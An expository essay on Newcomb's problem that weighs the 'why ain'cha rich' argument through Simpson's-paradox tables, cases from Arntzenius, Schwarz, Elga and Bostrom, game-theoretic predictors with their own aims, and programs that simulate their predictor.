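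Lewis then asked whether one-boxers must accept this moral, and concluded with regret that they need not. He imagined a predictor that changes sides. It announces that it will leave a million only when it expects the chooser to do whatever is irrational by the standards of EDT. Let m₁ be her probability that the box is full given one-boxing, and m₂ the same given two-boxing. EDT favours one-boxing when m₁ > m₂ + 0.001. There are three possibilities:

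- EDT favours two-boxing. Then one-boxing is the irrational act, so the predictor leaves the million for expected one-boxers, and m₁ is close to 1 and m₂ close to 0. But with those probabilities EDT favours one-boxing.
- EDT favours one-boxing. Then m₁ is close to 0 and m₂ close to 1, and EDT favours two-boxing.
- The two acts tie. Then neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million. Both probabilities are close to 0, and two-boxing wins by the visible $1,000.

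Every case contradicts itself, so the predictor can't carry out its plan. It could make followers of EDT poor only by surprising them, whereas two-boxers in the ordinary problem know what to expect. Some of Lewis's colleagues suggested that a chooser could escape the contradiction if he were certain that he would do the rational thing, because he could then infer that there is no million and take both boxes. Lewis answered that someone who is certain what he will do has stopped deliberating. He called the dispute a standoff, since each side can consistently hold its own view of whether the winnings prove anything.

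### Who is richer?

Take 100 players, half of whom one-box, and a predictor that is right about 45 of the 50 in each half.

| Opaque box | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 players, $1,000,000 each | 5 players, $1,001,000 each |
| Empty | 5 players, $0 each | 45 players, $1,000 each |
| Average | $900,000 | $101,000 |

One-boxers are richer on average by $799,000. Yet two-boxers are richer by $1,000 among the 50 players with a full box, and by the same amount among the 50 with an empty box. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every subgroup reverses in the pooled data. It happens here because nine in ten one-boxers had a full box and only one in ten two-boxers did.

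Both sides accept the numbers. One-boxers rely on the bottom row because a player who is about to choose doesn't know which upper row she is in, and her choice is excellent evidence about that. Two-boxers rely on the upper rows because her choice can't change which one she is in.

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the disagreement as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxed, and Chloe, who two-boxed. Erica says that a single game may come down to luck, so they should compare average winnings over a long series of games. Chloe agrees, but wants both players to get the same supply of full boxes. Two-boxing then always averages $1,000 more. In the series a two-boxer expects, 10 per cent of the boxes are full, so two-boxing averages $101,000 and one-boxing $100,000. In the series a one-boxer expects, 90 per cent are full, so two-boxing averages $901,000 and one-boxing $900,000. Chloe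 eventually proposes judging a chooser's rationality by the wealth she creates over the long run rather than the wealth she has.

Doing better in every subgroup isn't enough to show that an option is better. Among both the students who pass an exam and those who fail, the ones who didn't study may well have had a nicer term, but studying moves people from the failing group to the passing group. So the two-boxer also needs Nozick's restriction on dominance, which allows comparisons within groups only when the choice doesn't influence who is in which group. Followers of EDT reject that restriction.

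Arif Ahmed accepts that two-boxing is best given the chooser's situation, but says in his 2014 book that this "looks beside the point" (quoted in Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*). In Ahmed's view, causalists rely on a bare intuition that it matters how things would go if one acted otherwise, and keep it despite overwhelming evidence that people who ignore such matters end up richer. Schwarz replies that evidentialists also rely on an intuition, and give up a guaranteed $1,000 for it. He thinks practical rationality means making the best of one's situation.

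Schwarz illustrates this with two comparisons. Everyone who flies first class is rich and most people in economy are not, but this is no reason to buy a first-class ticket. Suppose also that a host offers a five-star menu to guests who have a record of endorsing CDT, and a choice of rotten rat meat or stale bread to those who have endorsed EDT. The causalists eat better, but this is no evidence about which theory is right. An evidentialist can fairly object that no theory recommends buying the ticket, and that the dinner guests know what is on their menus, unlike someone facing an opaque box. Schwarz grants that anyone who could choose her way of deciding *before* the prediction should become a one-boxer. Both sides agree on that, but in Newcomb's problem the prediction has already been made when the player chooses.

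The "opportunity defence" is the claim that poor two-boxers never had a chance at more. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues against it using Frankfurt cases, which come from the debate about free will. In these cases, someone stands ready to force an agent to make a particular choice if she is about to make a different one, but never has to step in. Those who use such cases usually say that the agent had no alternative. The paper argues that anyone who accepts this description can't also use the opportunity defence.

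Two-boxers can answer with their own taunt, "You could have done better." Nozick illustrated it with a friend who can see into the open back of the opaque box but may not speak. The chooser knows that the friend would advise taking both boxes, whatever is in the opaque one. Neal applies both taunts to the case of Susan, who has a lesion that causes both her smoking and her cancer. When asked "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?", she can convincingly answer that she has the lesion through no fault of her own. She can also rightly tell a non-smoker that he gave up a pleasure for nothing.

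### Cases in which evidentialists end up poorer

If comparing winnings is a good way to judge a theory, it should also work in other problems. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, describes a problem in which followers of EDT steadily lose money while followers of CDT make money.

Mary bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She knows the Yankees win 90 per cent of them. Before each game she must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees pays $1 if they win and costs $2 if they lose. A bet on the Red Sox pays $2 if they win and costs $1 if they lose. Just before she chooses, a perfect predictor of both her bets and the games tells her whether she will win her bet.

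If Mary hears that she will win her bet, then under EDT a bet on the Yankees is worth $1 and a bet on the Red Sox $2. If she hears that she will lose, the bets are worth −$2 and −$1. So she bets on the Red Sox every time, and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A follower of CDT holds the result of the game fixed, because her bet can't affect it. She values the Yankees bet at 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 and the Red Sox bet at −$0.70, so she ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees, and makes an average of 70 cents a game.

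Sorting the bets by announcement gives a familiar pattern:

| Announcement | 100 bets on the Yankees | 100 bets on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| "You will win" | 90 bets, +$1 each | 10 bets, +$2 each |
| "You will lose" | 10 bets, −$2 each | 90 bets, −$1 each |
| Average | +$0.70 | −$0.70 |

This is Simpson's paradox again, with the two sides swapped. Mary goes by the upper rows, in each of which the Red Sox bettors do better by $1, while the causalist goes by the averages. Both are consistent. Mary holds fixed what she knows, including the announcement. The causalist holds fixed only what Mary's bet can't influence, which excludes whether she wins, since that depends partly on which team she backs.

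Arntzenius's example works only if the causalist has no opinion about which bet she will make, an assumption he states in a footnote. If she were sure that she was about to back the Yankees, she could infer from "you will lose" that the Red Sox were going to win, and CDT would then favour switching. Ahmed and Price object on other grounds. They use Michael Dummett's account of when a belief in backward causation makes sense to argue that the example is subtly incoherent, and they also argue that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets.

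His second case is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. Followers of EDT and of CDT see an empty box, take both and leave with the small prize. People who would take only one box even when they can see inside both find that box full and get rich. (Followers of functional decision theory are among them.) Arntzenius calls such people insane, and thinks their wealth is hardly an argument that they are more rational than everyone else.

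### What the chooser can foresee

Ahmed answers both cases by counting only what the chooser can foresee on *her own evidence*. Mary has heard the announcement, so the fair comparison is with other bettors who have heard the same one, and among them the Red Sox bettors do better. Someone who sees that a transparent box is empty can't foresee getting a million, whatever she does. Gallow's Erica states the same idea as a rule that two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. The players with an opaque box all have the same evidence, so the rule lets a one-boxer pool them and use the bottom row of the first table.

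Schwarz accepts that EDT is never "foreseeably" worse in this sense, but asks why this is the sense that matters. Judging a choice by its expected payoff, given the act and the evidence at the time, is just judging it by EDT, so the argument assumes its conclusion. Schwarz's own rule counts two people as facing the same choice only if everything outside their control is the same, including what is in the opaque box. Ahmed notes in his book that two-boxers do better by that rule, but objects that nobody can justify it without assuming that CDT is right. Schwarz agrees, and thinks the same is true of Ahmed's rule. He concludes that arguments of this kind always beg the question.

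That seems right about the choice between the two rules. But it means the taunt gives one-boxers less support than it seemed to, because their winnings were supposed to be evidence that anyone could assess without first taking a side.

An earlier post by Schwarz, *Poor one-boxers* (2012), describes a pensioner who cares only about what he can spend today. Each morning he receives $100 if he one-boxed the day before and $1,000 if he two-boxed. A psychologist who predicts choices with 99 per cent accuracy then offers him a small Newcomb problem, with $10 in the transparent box and either $100 or nothing in the opaque one. Since he already has the morning's payment and doesn't care about tomorrow, EDT favours one box and CDT favours two. On most days, a one-boxer has $200 to spend and a two-boxer has $1,010.

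The two-boxer could now taunt the one-boxer, but Schwarz says this would be unfair, because the two-boxer doesn't choose two boxes for the sake of tomorrow's $1,000. In another version, the players are an endless line of selfish copies, and each one's basic payment depends on the previous copy's choice instead of his own. Lewis had argued that no predictor could make followers of EDT end up poorer than two-boxers, and the pension comes close to doing so by tying the large payment to yesterday's choice. Ahmed's rule also applies to this case. Among pensioners who received the same amount this morning, one-boxers get an average bonus of $99 and two-boxers get $11.

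Weatherson offers a case meant to be harder to answer than an earlier one by Wells, in which a follower of EDT pays to restrict her options before a later choice. Ahmed objected that the evidentialist and the causalist in Wells's example have different evidence from the start, since each knows which theory she will use later. Weatherson doubts that Ahmed can rely on this objection, because the one-boxer and the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs about their situation, with the one-boxer expecting a full box and the two-boxer an empty one.

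His own example is a game with a demon who predicts the chooser's strategy. A fair coin lands, and only the chooser sees it. She announces "Up" or "Down", and the demon guesses how the coin fell. Her payoffs are:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends Up. After tails, a follower of EDT reasons that if she announces Up, the demon has probably foreseen that she always does, has learned nothing, and will guess at random, for an average of 34. If she announces Down, the demon has probably foreseen that too and will guess tails, for 44, so she announces Down. But a demon who expects her to announce Up after heads and Down after tails can also tell when the coin landed heads, and then she gets 40. Her overall average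 is 42. Under the version of CDT that Gallow defends, the chooser announces Up every time, the demon always has to guess, and the average is 127.

A defender of EDT can still say that, on the evidence she has after tails, Down is the better announcement. Her losses come after heads, when both choosers do the same thing. Weatherson uses this feature against the taunt. If the 400 were replaced with a smaller positive number, the follower of EDT would have the higher average over the game when that number was below 60, and the causalist would when it was above 60. But that number is a payoff after heads, and the two theories disagree only about what to do after tails. So he argues that comparing total winnings shows which theory would have been more profitable to adopt at the outset, not which act is rational now. He doesn't take the game as an argument for Gallow's theory, which does worse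 than EDT in Newcomb's problem.

### Richer in every town

In Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem, everyone gets the same forecast. A chooser who doesn't know which act is more popular can still think the forecast is 80 per cent likely to be right about her. Under EDT, one-boxing then has an expected value of $800,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of $201,000.

But if anyone in the population has a full box, everyone has. When most people one-box, the one-boxers get $1,000,000 each and the few two-boxers get $1,001,000. When most people two-box, the two-boxers get $1,000 each and the few one-boxers get nothing. Either way, two-boxers leave $1,000 richer than one-boxers, even though they expected to be poor and the one-boxers expected to be rich. Neal concludes that the taunt fails here, and hopes this will make two-boxing seem more natural to readers in the standard problem.

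A one-boxer can revive the taunt by pooling many towns, half with an 80 per cent share of one-boxers and half with a 20 per cent share. Over all of them, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. The towns now correspond to the full and empty boxes in the first table. Once more, whether she may pool them depends on which people face the same choice. Still, the example makes her position harder to defend, because nobody in any town would see the one-boxers there doing better.

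### Two professors who give electric shocks

Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, gives each theory an embarrassing representative. Professor Causey keeps sticking his finger into wall outlets to reduce the number of shocks he gets. The outlets scan the brain of anyone who approaches and predict whether that person will touch them. If an outlet predicts a touch, it gives a shock when touched and a slightly worse shock, from a distance, when not. If it predicts no touch, it gives no shock, and plays a pleasant melody when touched. Touching is better whatever the prediction, so Causey touches and gets a shock every time, while students who haven't taken his course walk past unharmed.

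Last week, a device predicted whether Professor Evidentia would shock her visitor with a stun gun today. If it predicted that she would, it left the visitor alone; if it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave the visitor twenty shocks. Shocking the visitor now is strong evidence of one shock in total, and holding back is strong evidence of twenty. Evidentia wants to spare the visitor pain, so she prepares to shock her. The visitor remembers last week and offers to say what happened, but Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears. Either answer would make the extra shock seem pointless to her, so she would hold back, and the device would have predicted that and given the visitor twenty shocks.

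Most people feel that both professors are acting absurdly. Elga points out that the two situations have the same structure, and that almost no decision theorist holds a view on which both professors are irrational. He suspects that irrelevant details mislead our intuitions in at least one of the stories, and he doesn't conclude that both theories are false. Readers may suspect, for instance, that Causey's outlets are ordinary, and if Causey took that suspicion seriously enough, even by CDT's standards he shouldn't touch them. Elga concludes that a defender of either theory also has to explain why the opposite verdict is so tempting. One-boxers who rely on the taunt have to explain why Evidentia seems irrational, and two-boxers have to explain why Causey does.

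### A chooser with no predecessors

The first table records only the results of ordinary players, so it has no entries for a chooser who is herself a predictor. Ahmed's rule allows comparisons only between choosers with the same evidence. Neal quotes Ahmed as saying that someone facing Newcomb's problem has no evidence that "relevantly distinguishes him" from the others who ever face it. But a peer predictor knows that she can forecast choices like the one she is about to make. If that difference is relevant, the one-boxers' millions are not a guide to her choice, just as the Yankees bettors' profits are not a guide to Mary's.

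She may still be convinced that the 90 per cent accuracy applies to her, and calculate that one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. But nobody like her has ever collected either sum. For her, step 1 of Ahmed and Price's argument is a forecast of winnings based on the same conditional probabilities that EDT uses. A two-boxer who disputes using those probabilities this way has no observed winnings to explain away. The two-boxer's own argument is that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever is in the box, which never depended on a record.

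## What changes when the predictor has aims of its own?

So far the predictor has had an accuracy and a rule for filling the box, but no stated reason to follow the rule. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) notes that the predictor in the literature on Newcomb's problem is generally not a strategic player. But a real predictor would probably want something, such as a good reputation or its own money back. It might then build its record partly by means other than foreseeing choices, and the next chooser would have to allow for that.

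### A predictor that wants to be right

Suppose the predictor earns 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and someone else supplies the prizes. The chooser cares only about dollars. Each cell gives her payoff first and the predictor's second:

| | Predicts one-boxing (box full) | Predicts two-boxing (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000; 1 | $0; 0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000; 0 | $1,000; 1 |

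A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Two-boxing pays the chooser $1,000 more whatever the predictor predicts, so she two-boxes in any equilibrium, even if the predictor randomizes. Since she is certain to two-box, the predictor does best by predicting two-boxing. So there is only one equilibrium, in which the opaque box is empty and she leaves with $1,000.

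In this equilibrium the predictor is always right without examining anyone. It only needs to know the payoffs and expect the players to act on them. After 100 games it would have a perfect record with no one-boxers in it.

The chooser would be far better off if she one-boxed and the box were full, and the predictor would do just as well. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, look for ways to reach outcomes like this. One of their games has Newcomb's structure, except that the predictor would rather be right about a one-boxer than about a two-boxer. They use it to model the 2015 conflict between Iran and Israel over Iran's nuclear programme. Their chooser knows that the forecast is correct with probability p, and she picks the act with the higher expected payoff, conditional on that act. If each outcome is worth its rank, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best),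 she one-boxes when p is above 3/4. With Newcomb's prizes, the same formula gives a threshold of 1,001,000/2,000,000, or 0.5005.

This threshold is the same as EDT's because Brams and Kilgour escape the poor equilibrium by assuming that the chooser calculates as EDT does, even where this conflicts with dominance. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already treated the problem as a game. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, objects that Brams took the predictor's accuracy as given, and that this generally conflicts with the equilibrium. In a game, the predictor's accuracy depends on what both players do. A chooser who expects the box to be full because she will one-box can still gain $1,000 by taking both boxes, so she and the predictor are not in equilibrium.

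### Committing before the prediction

If the chooser moves first, she can sign a contract in front of the predictor that makes her forfeit everything if she takes both boxes. The predictor then earns its payoff of 1 by filling the opaque box, and she gets $1,000,000. If she bound herself to two-boxing instead, she would get $1,000. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits and the other sees the commitment before acting. A follower of CDT would also sign, because the contract causes the box to be full, and would pay up to $999,000 to do so. Signing after the predictor has moved would gain her nothing and cost her $1,000.

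The blog post *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* argues that this accounts for the whole dispute. Someone deciding in the moment should two-box, someone deciding beforehand should commit to one-boxing, and people get confused because they slide between the two. The post compares the chooser to a central bank. In John Broome's version of the comparison, which Weber describes, a government is deciding whether to expand the money supply:

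| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| No expansion | No change (second best) | Recession (worst) |
| Expansion | More employment (best) | Inflation (third best) |

The government ranks these outcomes as the chooser ranks hers, with the public as the predictor. The public expects expansion because it can see, without any record of past accuracy, that the government would gain by it once expectations are fixed. The government ends up with inflation.

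The post is right that committing and choosing are different decisions. But Newcomb's problem specifies that the choice comes after the prediction, and one-boxers think the chooser should take one box even then, without a contract. Being predictable is also weaker than being committed. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* points out that the other player in a Stackelberg game can normally count on seeing the commitment, whereas a player who may be simulated doesn't know whether the other player has simulated them.

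A chooser who can commit visibly to a randomizing device does slightly better still. If her device picks one box with probability 0.501, the predictor has a 0.501 chance of being right if it predicts one-boxing and 0.499 if it doesn't, so it fills the box. She then averages $1,000,000 + 0.499 × $1,000, or $1,000,499, and the predictor's accuracy falls almost to chance. Nozick's rule that anyone who randomizes finds an empty box would prevent this. Neal called that rule unmotivated, but a predictor that cares about its record has a motive for it. It would have to bind itself to the rule in advance, because once it faces a chooser already committed to the device, filling the box gives it the better chance of being right.

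### A predictor that pays the million itself

Suppose next that the predictor supplies the prizes and values a correct prediction at v dollars. Let q be its credence that the chooser will one-box. A full box costs it $1,000,000 whatever she does, since both options include the opaque box. A two-boxer takes the visible $1,000 in either case, so that sum drops out of the comparison. What remains is:

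Filling the box: qv − 1,000,000

Leaving it empty: (1 − q)v

So the predictor fills the box only if

v(2q − 1) > 1,000,000

| Value of a correct prediction | The predictor fills the box when q is above |
|---|---|
| $1,000,000 or less | never |
| $1,250,000 | 0.90 |
| $2,000,000 | 0.75 |
| $10,000,000 | 0.55 |
| $100,000,000 | 0.505 |

Such a predictor leaves the box empty for some people it expects to one-box. Suppose half of all players one-box with probability 0.7 and half with probability 0.1, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart. If it cared only about accuracy, it would fill the box for the first group alone. It would then be right about 87.5 per cent of one-boxers and 75 per cent of two-boxers, and EDT would recommend one box. But with its own aims and v at $2,000,000, it leaves every box empty, because 0.7 is below the threshold of 0.75. Although it can read people equally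 well in both cases, it is now right about all the two-boxers and wrong about all the one-boxers, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

Visible commitment is also less effective. A binding contract raises q to 1, but a predictor with v below $1,000,000 would rather be wrong than pay, so a chooser who signed would get nothing. The randomizing device, with its 0.501 chance of one-boxing, would get her a full box only if v were above $500 million.

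A record that includes full boxes therefore shows that the predictor valued being right at more than $1,000,000 in those games, unless someone else supplied the money. It may not value being right as highly in the next game. A predictor that sells forecasts has more to gain from a correct prediction in front of customers than from one in private, so a chooser who meets it in private has less reason to expect a full box. If being right is now worth less than $1,000,000 to the predictor, the box is empty whichever option she takes.

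### Choosing the players

A predictor can also protect its record by refusing to play with people it can't predict well. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Omega selects who plays. Suppose that 10 per cent of people are 99 per cent likely to one-box, another 10 per cent are 99 per cent likely to two-box, and the remaining 80 per cent are equally likely to do either, so nobody can do better than guess about them. A predictor that plays with everyone is right 59.8 per cent of the time. If it plays only with the two predictable groups, it is right 99 per cent of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike.

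How much this matters to the next chooser depends on how she came to be playing. If the predictor selected her by the same standard, that is evidence that she is predictable, and the 0.99 applies to her. If its employer drew her name at random, she should use 0.598. EDT still favours one-boxing at that figure, with an expected payoff of $598,000 against $403,000 for two-boxing. But if she knows that the predictor first turned her down and then had to play with her anyway, she must belong to the torn group. The forecast about her is then right only half the time, and EDT favours two-boxing by $1,000. A peer predictor could easily be in this position, since a predictor that guards its record has good reason to avoid a rival who might work out its forecast. To judge a record, the chooser would want to know how many people the predictor refused as well as how many it got right.

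A predictor that wants to protect both its record and its money can simply play only with people it is almost sure will two-box. Each game costs it $1,000, and its record is nearly perfect. An invitation to play is then bad news, because the opaque box is empty for everyone invited. Neal excludes this case by requiring that the selection of players not remove everyone who would end up making one of the two choices, or everyone inclined to think carefully. The selection may still be limited to, say, people between 15 and 75, or people who have read a book on decision theory. The requirement about careful thinkers also matters here, because they may change their minds late, and a predictor with a reputation to protect might prefer to leave them out.

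### One game or two?

In the first table, the chooser picks a row and the predictor picks a column. Wolpert and Benford argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree because they have different ideas of what each player gets to pick. Let y be the choice and g the prediction. Their joint probability can be split up in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

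P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

A character called Fearful uses the first line. In his game, the predictor sets P(g | y), its accuracy, and the chooser sets P(y). If the accuracy is high, his best strategy is to one-box with certainty. Realist uses the second line. In his game, the predictor sets P(g), the chance of each prediction, and the chooser sets P(y | g), which he makes the same for both values of g because he doesn't know the prediction. His best strategy is to two-box.

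Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor fixes its accuracy at 0.9 and the chooser is equally likely to take one box or two. Then she one-boxes in 90 per cent of the cases where it predicted one-boxing and 10 per cent of those where it predicted two-boxing. Her choice is therefore correlated with the prediction, but Realist assumes the two are independent. The games are compatible only if she is certain to one-box or certain to two-box. The same conflict arises at any accuracy above one half, so they call the predictor's supposed perfection a red herring. They conclude that each game has a unique correct answer and that Newcomb's question doesn't specify which game is being played.

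The difference is clearer when the prediction comes after the choice. Fearful then worries that the predictor has seen what he did, while Realist believes that he can hide it completely and that the predictor will have to guess.

Neal objects that Realist's game leaves out the defining feature of the problem, a predictor with some skill. If the choice and the prediction were independent, a 90 per cent record could come only from luck or from a population in which nearly everyone makes the same choice. He adds that a prediction can depend on the choice probabilistically without depending on it causally.

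This objection seems decisive against Realist as a portrait of the two-boxer. Without assuming Realist's independence, a two-boxer can accept that nine in ten players like her find what the predictor's accuracy would lead them to expect, and still point out that the second box adds $1,000 in every case. Fearful isn't a perfect portrait either. In a footnote, Wolpert and Benford concede that conventional game theory could capture his reasoning only with the commitment game, in which the chooser moves first and the predictor observes the move. Newcomb's order of events excludes that game. Their point that accuracy belongs to the pair of players still holds. If the chooser can toss an unpredictable coin, no predictor can be right about her more than half the time, however good its record with others.

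### If she had chosen differently

Nash's definition of equilibrium holds one player's move fixed while the other's varies. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) drops this assumption. Its players believe that everyone has foreseen the whole course of the game, and that if one of them had chosen differently, the others would have foreseen that too and acted accordingly. The paper calls this "one-boxer rationality" and presents it as no less rational than the usual kind.

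They illustrate it with a small game about trust:

- Peter moves first. If he stops, both players get 0.
- If he goes on, Mary moves. If she cooperates, both get 1. If she defects, she gets 2 and Peter gets −1.

The standard method is *backward induction*, which starts from the last move. If Mary gets to move, she prefers 2 to 1, so she defects. Peter foresees this and stops, because 0 is better than −1, and both get 0.

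Fourny and colleagues start from the first move and ask which outcomes would still happen if the players foresaw them. Suppose Peter foresees that he will go on and Mary will defect. He would then stop, and the outcome he foresaw wouldn't happen, so both players rule it out. Now if Peter stops, both get 0, and if he goes on, Mary cooperates and both get 1. He therefore goes on. This outcome is the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium. They prove that every game of this type has exactly one, provided that players always know where they are in the game, chance plays no part and nobody is indifferent between two outcomes. They also prove that no other outcome is better for both players.

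Newcomb's problem isn't a game of this type, because the chooser doesn't know which move the predictor has made. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extends the idea to games written as tables. His method repeatedly deletes any outcome that gives a player less than he or she could guarantee, counting only the outcomes still left. Since it doesn't allow ties, take the ranks from Brams and Kilgour's game, with 4 the best and the chooser's rank first:

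| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Two-boxing | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

The chooser can guarantee herself 2 by two-boxing, which eliminates the outcome that gives her 1. The predictor can guarantee itself 2 by leaving the box empty, which eliminates the outcome that gives it 1. The two remaining outcomes are those in which the prediction is correct. One-boxing now guarantees the chooser 3, which eliminates the outcome that gives her 2 and leaves only one-boxing with a full box.

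A two-boxer will ask what stops Mary from defecting once Peter has continued, since he has already moved and she would get 2 instead of 1. Fourny and colleagues answer that she rules it out herself, because if she were going to defect, Peter would have foreseen it and she would never have had a turn. They deny that this involves any influence on the past, but they equate this dependence with a statistical correlation, which is the step two-boxers reject. In Nozick's example, the son would have had the same father whichever career he chose, despite the correlation between career and father. A record can establish that choices and predictions are correlated, but it can't by itself show that the prediction about this chooser would have been different if she had chosen differently.

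Fourny notes that the players need only believe in their mutual foresight, whether or not the belief is correct. The theory therefore describes people who think of themselves as predictable well. It is less reassuring for Peter, because he loses 1 if he is wrong about Mary.

### A predictor that may wait

A predictor that cares only about being right has an even better plan than choosing its players, which is to look at the choice before settling what is in the box. Weber builds this possibility into his game. The predictor loses something by any error. It fills the box or leaves it empty at the start, but the chooser thinks there is a probability p that it will see her choice and be able to change the contents. In those cases one-boxing brings her a million dollars that she wouldn't otherwise get. Two-boxing always brings her an extra $1,000. So she one-boxes when

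p × 1,000,000 ≥ 1,000

that is, when p is at least 0.001. The predictor knows her p, works out what she will do, and is always right.

Weber presents this as a resolution of the paradox that requires no record. It is more of a change of subject, because the usual rules set p at zero, and with any higher p her choice may cause the box to be full. Yet it may explain some actual one-boxing, because few people would be 99.9 per cent sure that a mysterious being wasn't cheating. It also makes the predictor's record look better than it is. If people's values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a predictor that assumed everybody would one-box would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

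The same caution applies to any predictor that sometimes waits. Suppose it waits in half its games and is always right in those. If its overall record is 95 per cent, its real forecasts were right 90 per cent of the time. If its overall record is 75 per cent, they were no better than coin tosses.

*The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom 2001) adds a second forecaster. Predictor has an excellent record, and in about half of cases he moves before the chooser does. Otherwise he waits to see her choice and puts the million in the box if and only if she takes just that box. She doesn't know whether he has already moved. A Metapredictor, who has an excellent record of predicting both her choices and Predictor's, tells her that either she will two-box and Predictor will move after her, or she will one-box and Predictor has already moved.

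A follower of EDT finds this easy. One-boxing goes with a million dollars and two-boxing with a thousand, whenever Predictor moves. For a follower of CDT, let s be her credence that Predictor is waiting. The comparison has the same form as Weber's:

U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = s × 1,000,000 − 1,000

She should one-box if s is above 0.001, but s depends on what she expects to do. If she expects to two-box, the Metapredictor's statement implies that Predictor is waiting, so her choice will determine what is in the box and she should one-box. If she expects to one-box, the statement implies that Predictor has already moved, so she should two-box. Bostrom says that this reasoning goes on without end. The only exception is when she is 99.9 per cent sure that she will one-box, because s is then exactly 0.001 and the two options tie.

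The loop depends on how far she trusts the Metapredictor. Let m be her credence that his statement is true, whichever option she takes. If she is sure that she will one-box, s is 1 − m. With m at 0.99, there is a 1 per cent chance that Predictor is waiting, so one-boxing gains her $10,000 in expectation and loses her $1,000. CDT then recommends one-boxing whatever she expects to do, and there is no loop. The loop arises only if she is at least 99.9 per cent sure that the Metapredictor is right. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another success after n successes in a row at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a record of 100 out of 100 supports a credence of only about 0.99. To support 99.9 per cent, the Metapredictor would need a record of nearly a thousand forecasts, all correct.

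## Can a chooser who predicts the predictor beat it?

Unlike anyone in the record, a peer predictor can work out the forecast before choosing. If she finds that the opaque box is full, she can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. But the predictor may know that she has this ability, and if it expects her to use it, it already has a good idea of what she will do.

### A stronger chooser who gets $1,000

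Start with a chooser much more powerful than the predictor. Gary Drescher proposed this version of Newcomb's problem in 2010, and Vladimir Slepnev gave it a formal treatment in 2011 under the name "Agent simulates predictor". Both players are computer programs. The chooser has time to run the predictor's program from beginning to end. The predictor doesn't have time to run hers, but it can read her program and reason about it in general terms. The game then goes like this:

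1. The chooser's program runs the predictor's program and gets its forecast.
2. She treats the forecast as a fixed fact and applies the dominance argument.
3. So her program two-boxes whatever the forecast turns out to be.
4. The predictor sees this from her program and leaves the box empty.
5. She runs the predictor, learns that the box is empty, takes both and gets $1,000.

The predictor can manage step 4, despite being the weaker player, because it can skip the chooser's long calculation, which makes no difference to her choice. In the same way, someone who can't multiply two 100-digit numbers still knows that a calculator will show zero if it multiplies them and then multiplies the result by zero.

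EDT recommends that she take both boxes, just as CDT does. Once she has run the simulation, her probability that the box is full is either 0 or 1, so her choice gives her no further evidence about what it contains. She predicts the predictor perfectly but doesn't beat it, because it correctly forecast that she would take both boxes, and she gets only $1,000. An ordinary follower of EDT, who can't run the simulation, takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The extra computing power therefore costs the stronger chooser $999,000.

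The same thing can happen in bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. One player is an excellent predictor, and the other is an ordinary person who has heard how well it predicts. The person writes 9, expecting the predictor to foresee this and settle for 1, and it does. If the predictor couldn't foresee the 9, the person would have no reason to risk writing it.

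### Choosing before looking

An obvious fix is for the chooser to decide before running the simulation. If she settles on one-boxing in an early part of her program that the predictor can follow, the predictor fills the box.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) proposes a more flexible approach. The chooser uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them the longer it runs. She runs it briefly and uses the rough probabilities to pick a *policy*, a rule for how to act on whatever a longer run reveals. The predictor has time to follow the brief run but not the long one. So when she picks her policy, she doesn't yet know the forecast, and the forecast will depend on her pick. At that stage, "one-box whatever I find out later" looks much better than "two-box whatever I find out later".

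One predictor in the post fills the box if it is at least 95 per cent confident that the chooser will one-box. The chooser then does best by one-boxing with a probability just over 0.95, which earns about $1,000,050 on average. Another predictor puts in a share of the money equal to its confidence, and against it the chooser should one-box every time.

Even so, abramdemski calls policy selection a "dirty trick", because it works only if the timing is right. The chooser already knows the forecast if she picks a policy too late, and her beliefs are nonsense if she picks it too early. The post suggests setting the length of the brief run to the logarithm of the full run's length. For a full run of a million steps, that is about 20 steps in base 2, which is too few to understand Newcomb's problem. The guarantees hold only as the running time grows without limit. Martín Soto argues in a comment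 that no general solution exists, because a chooser would already have to know which information she is better off without.

A two-boxer can accept all of this, because the repairs only advise what sort of program to be when the predictor reads it. After the long run is over and the chooser has learned that the box is full, she still leaves $1,000 behind if she follows her policy.

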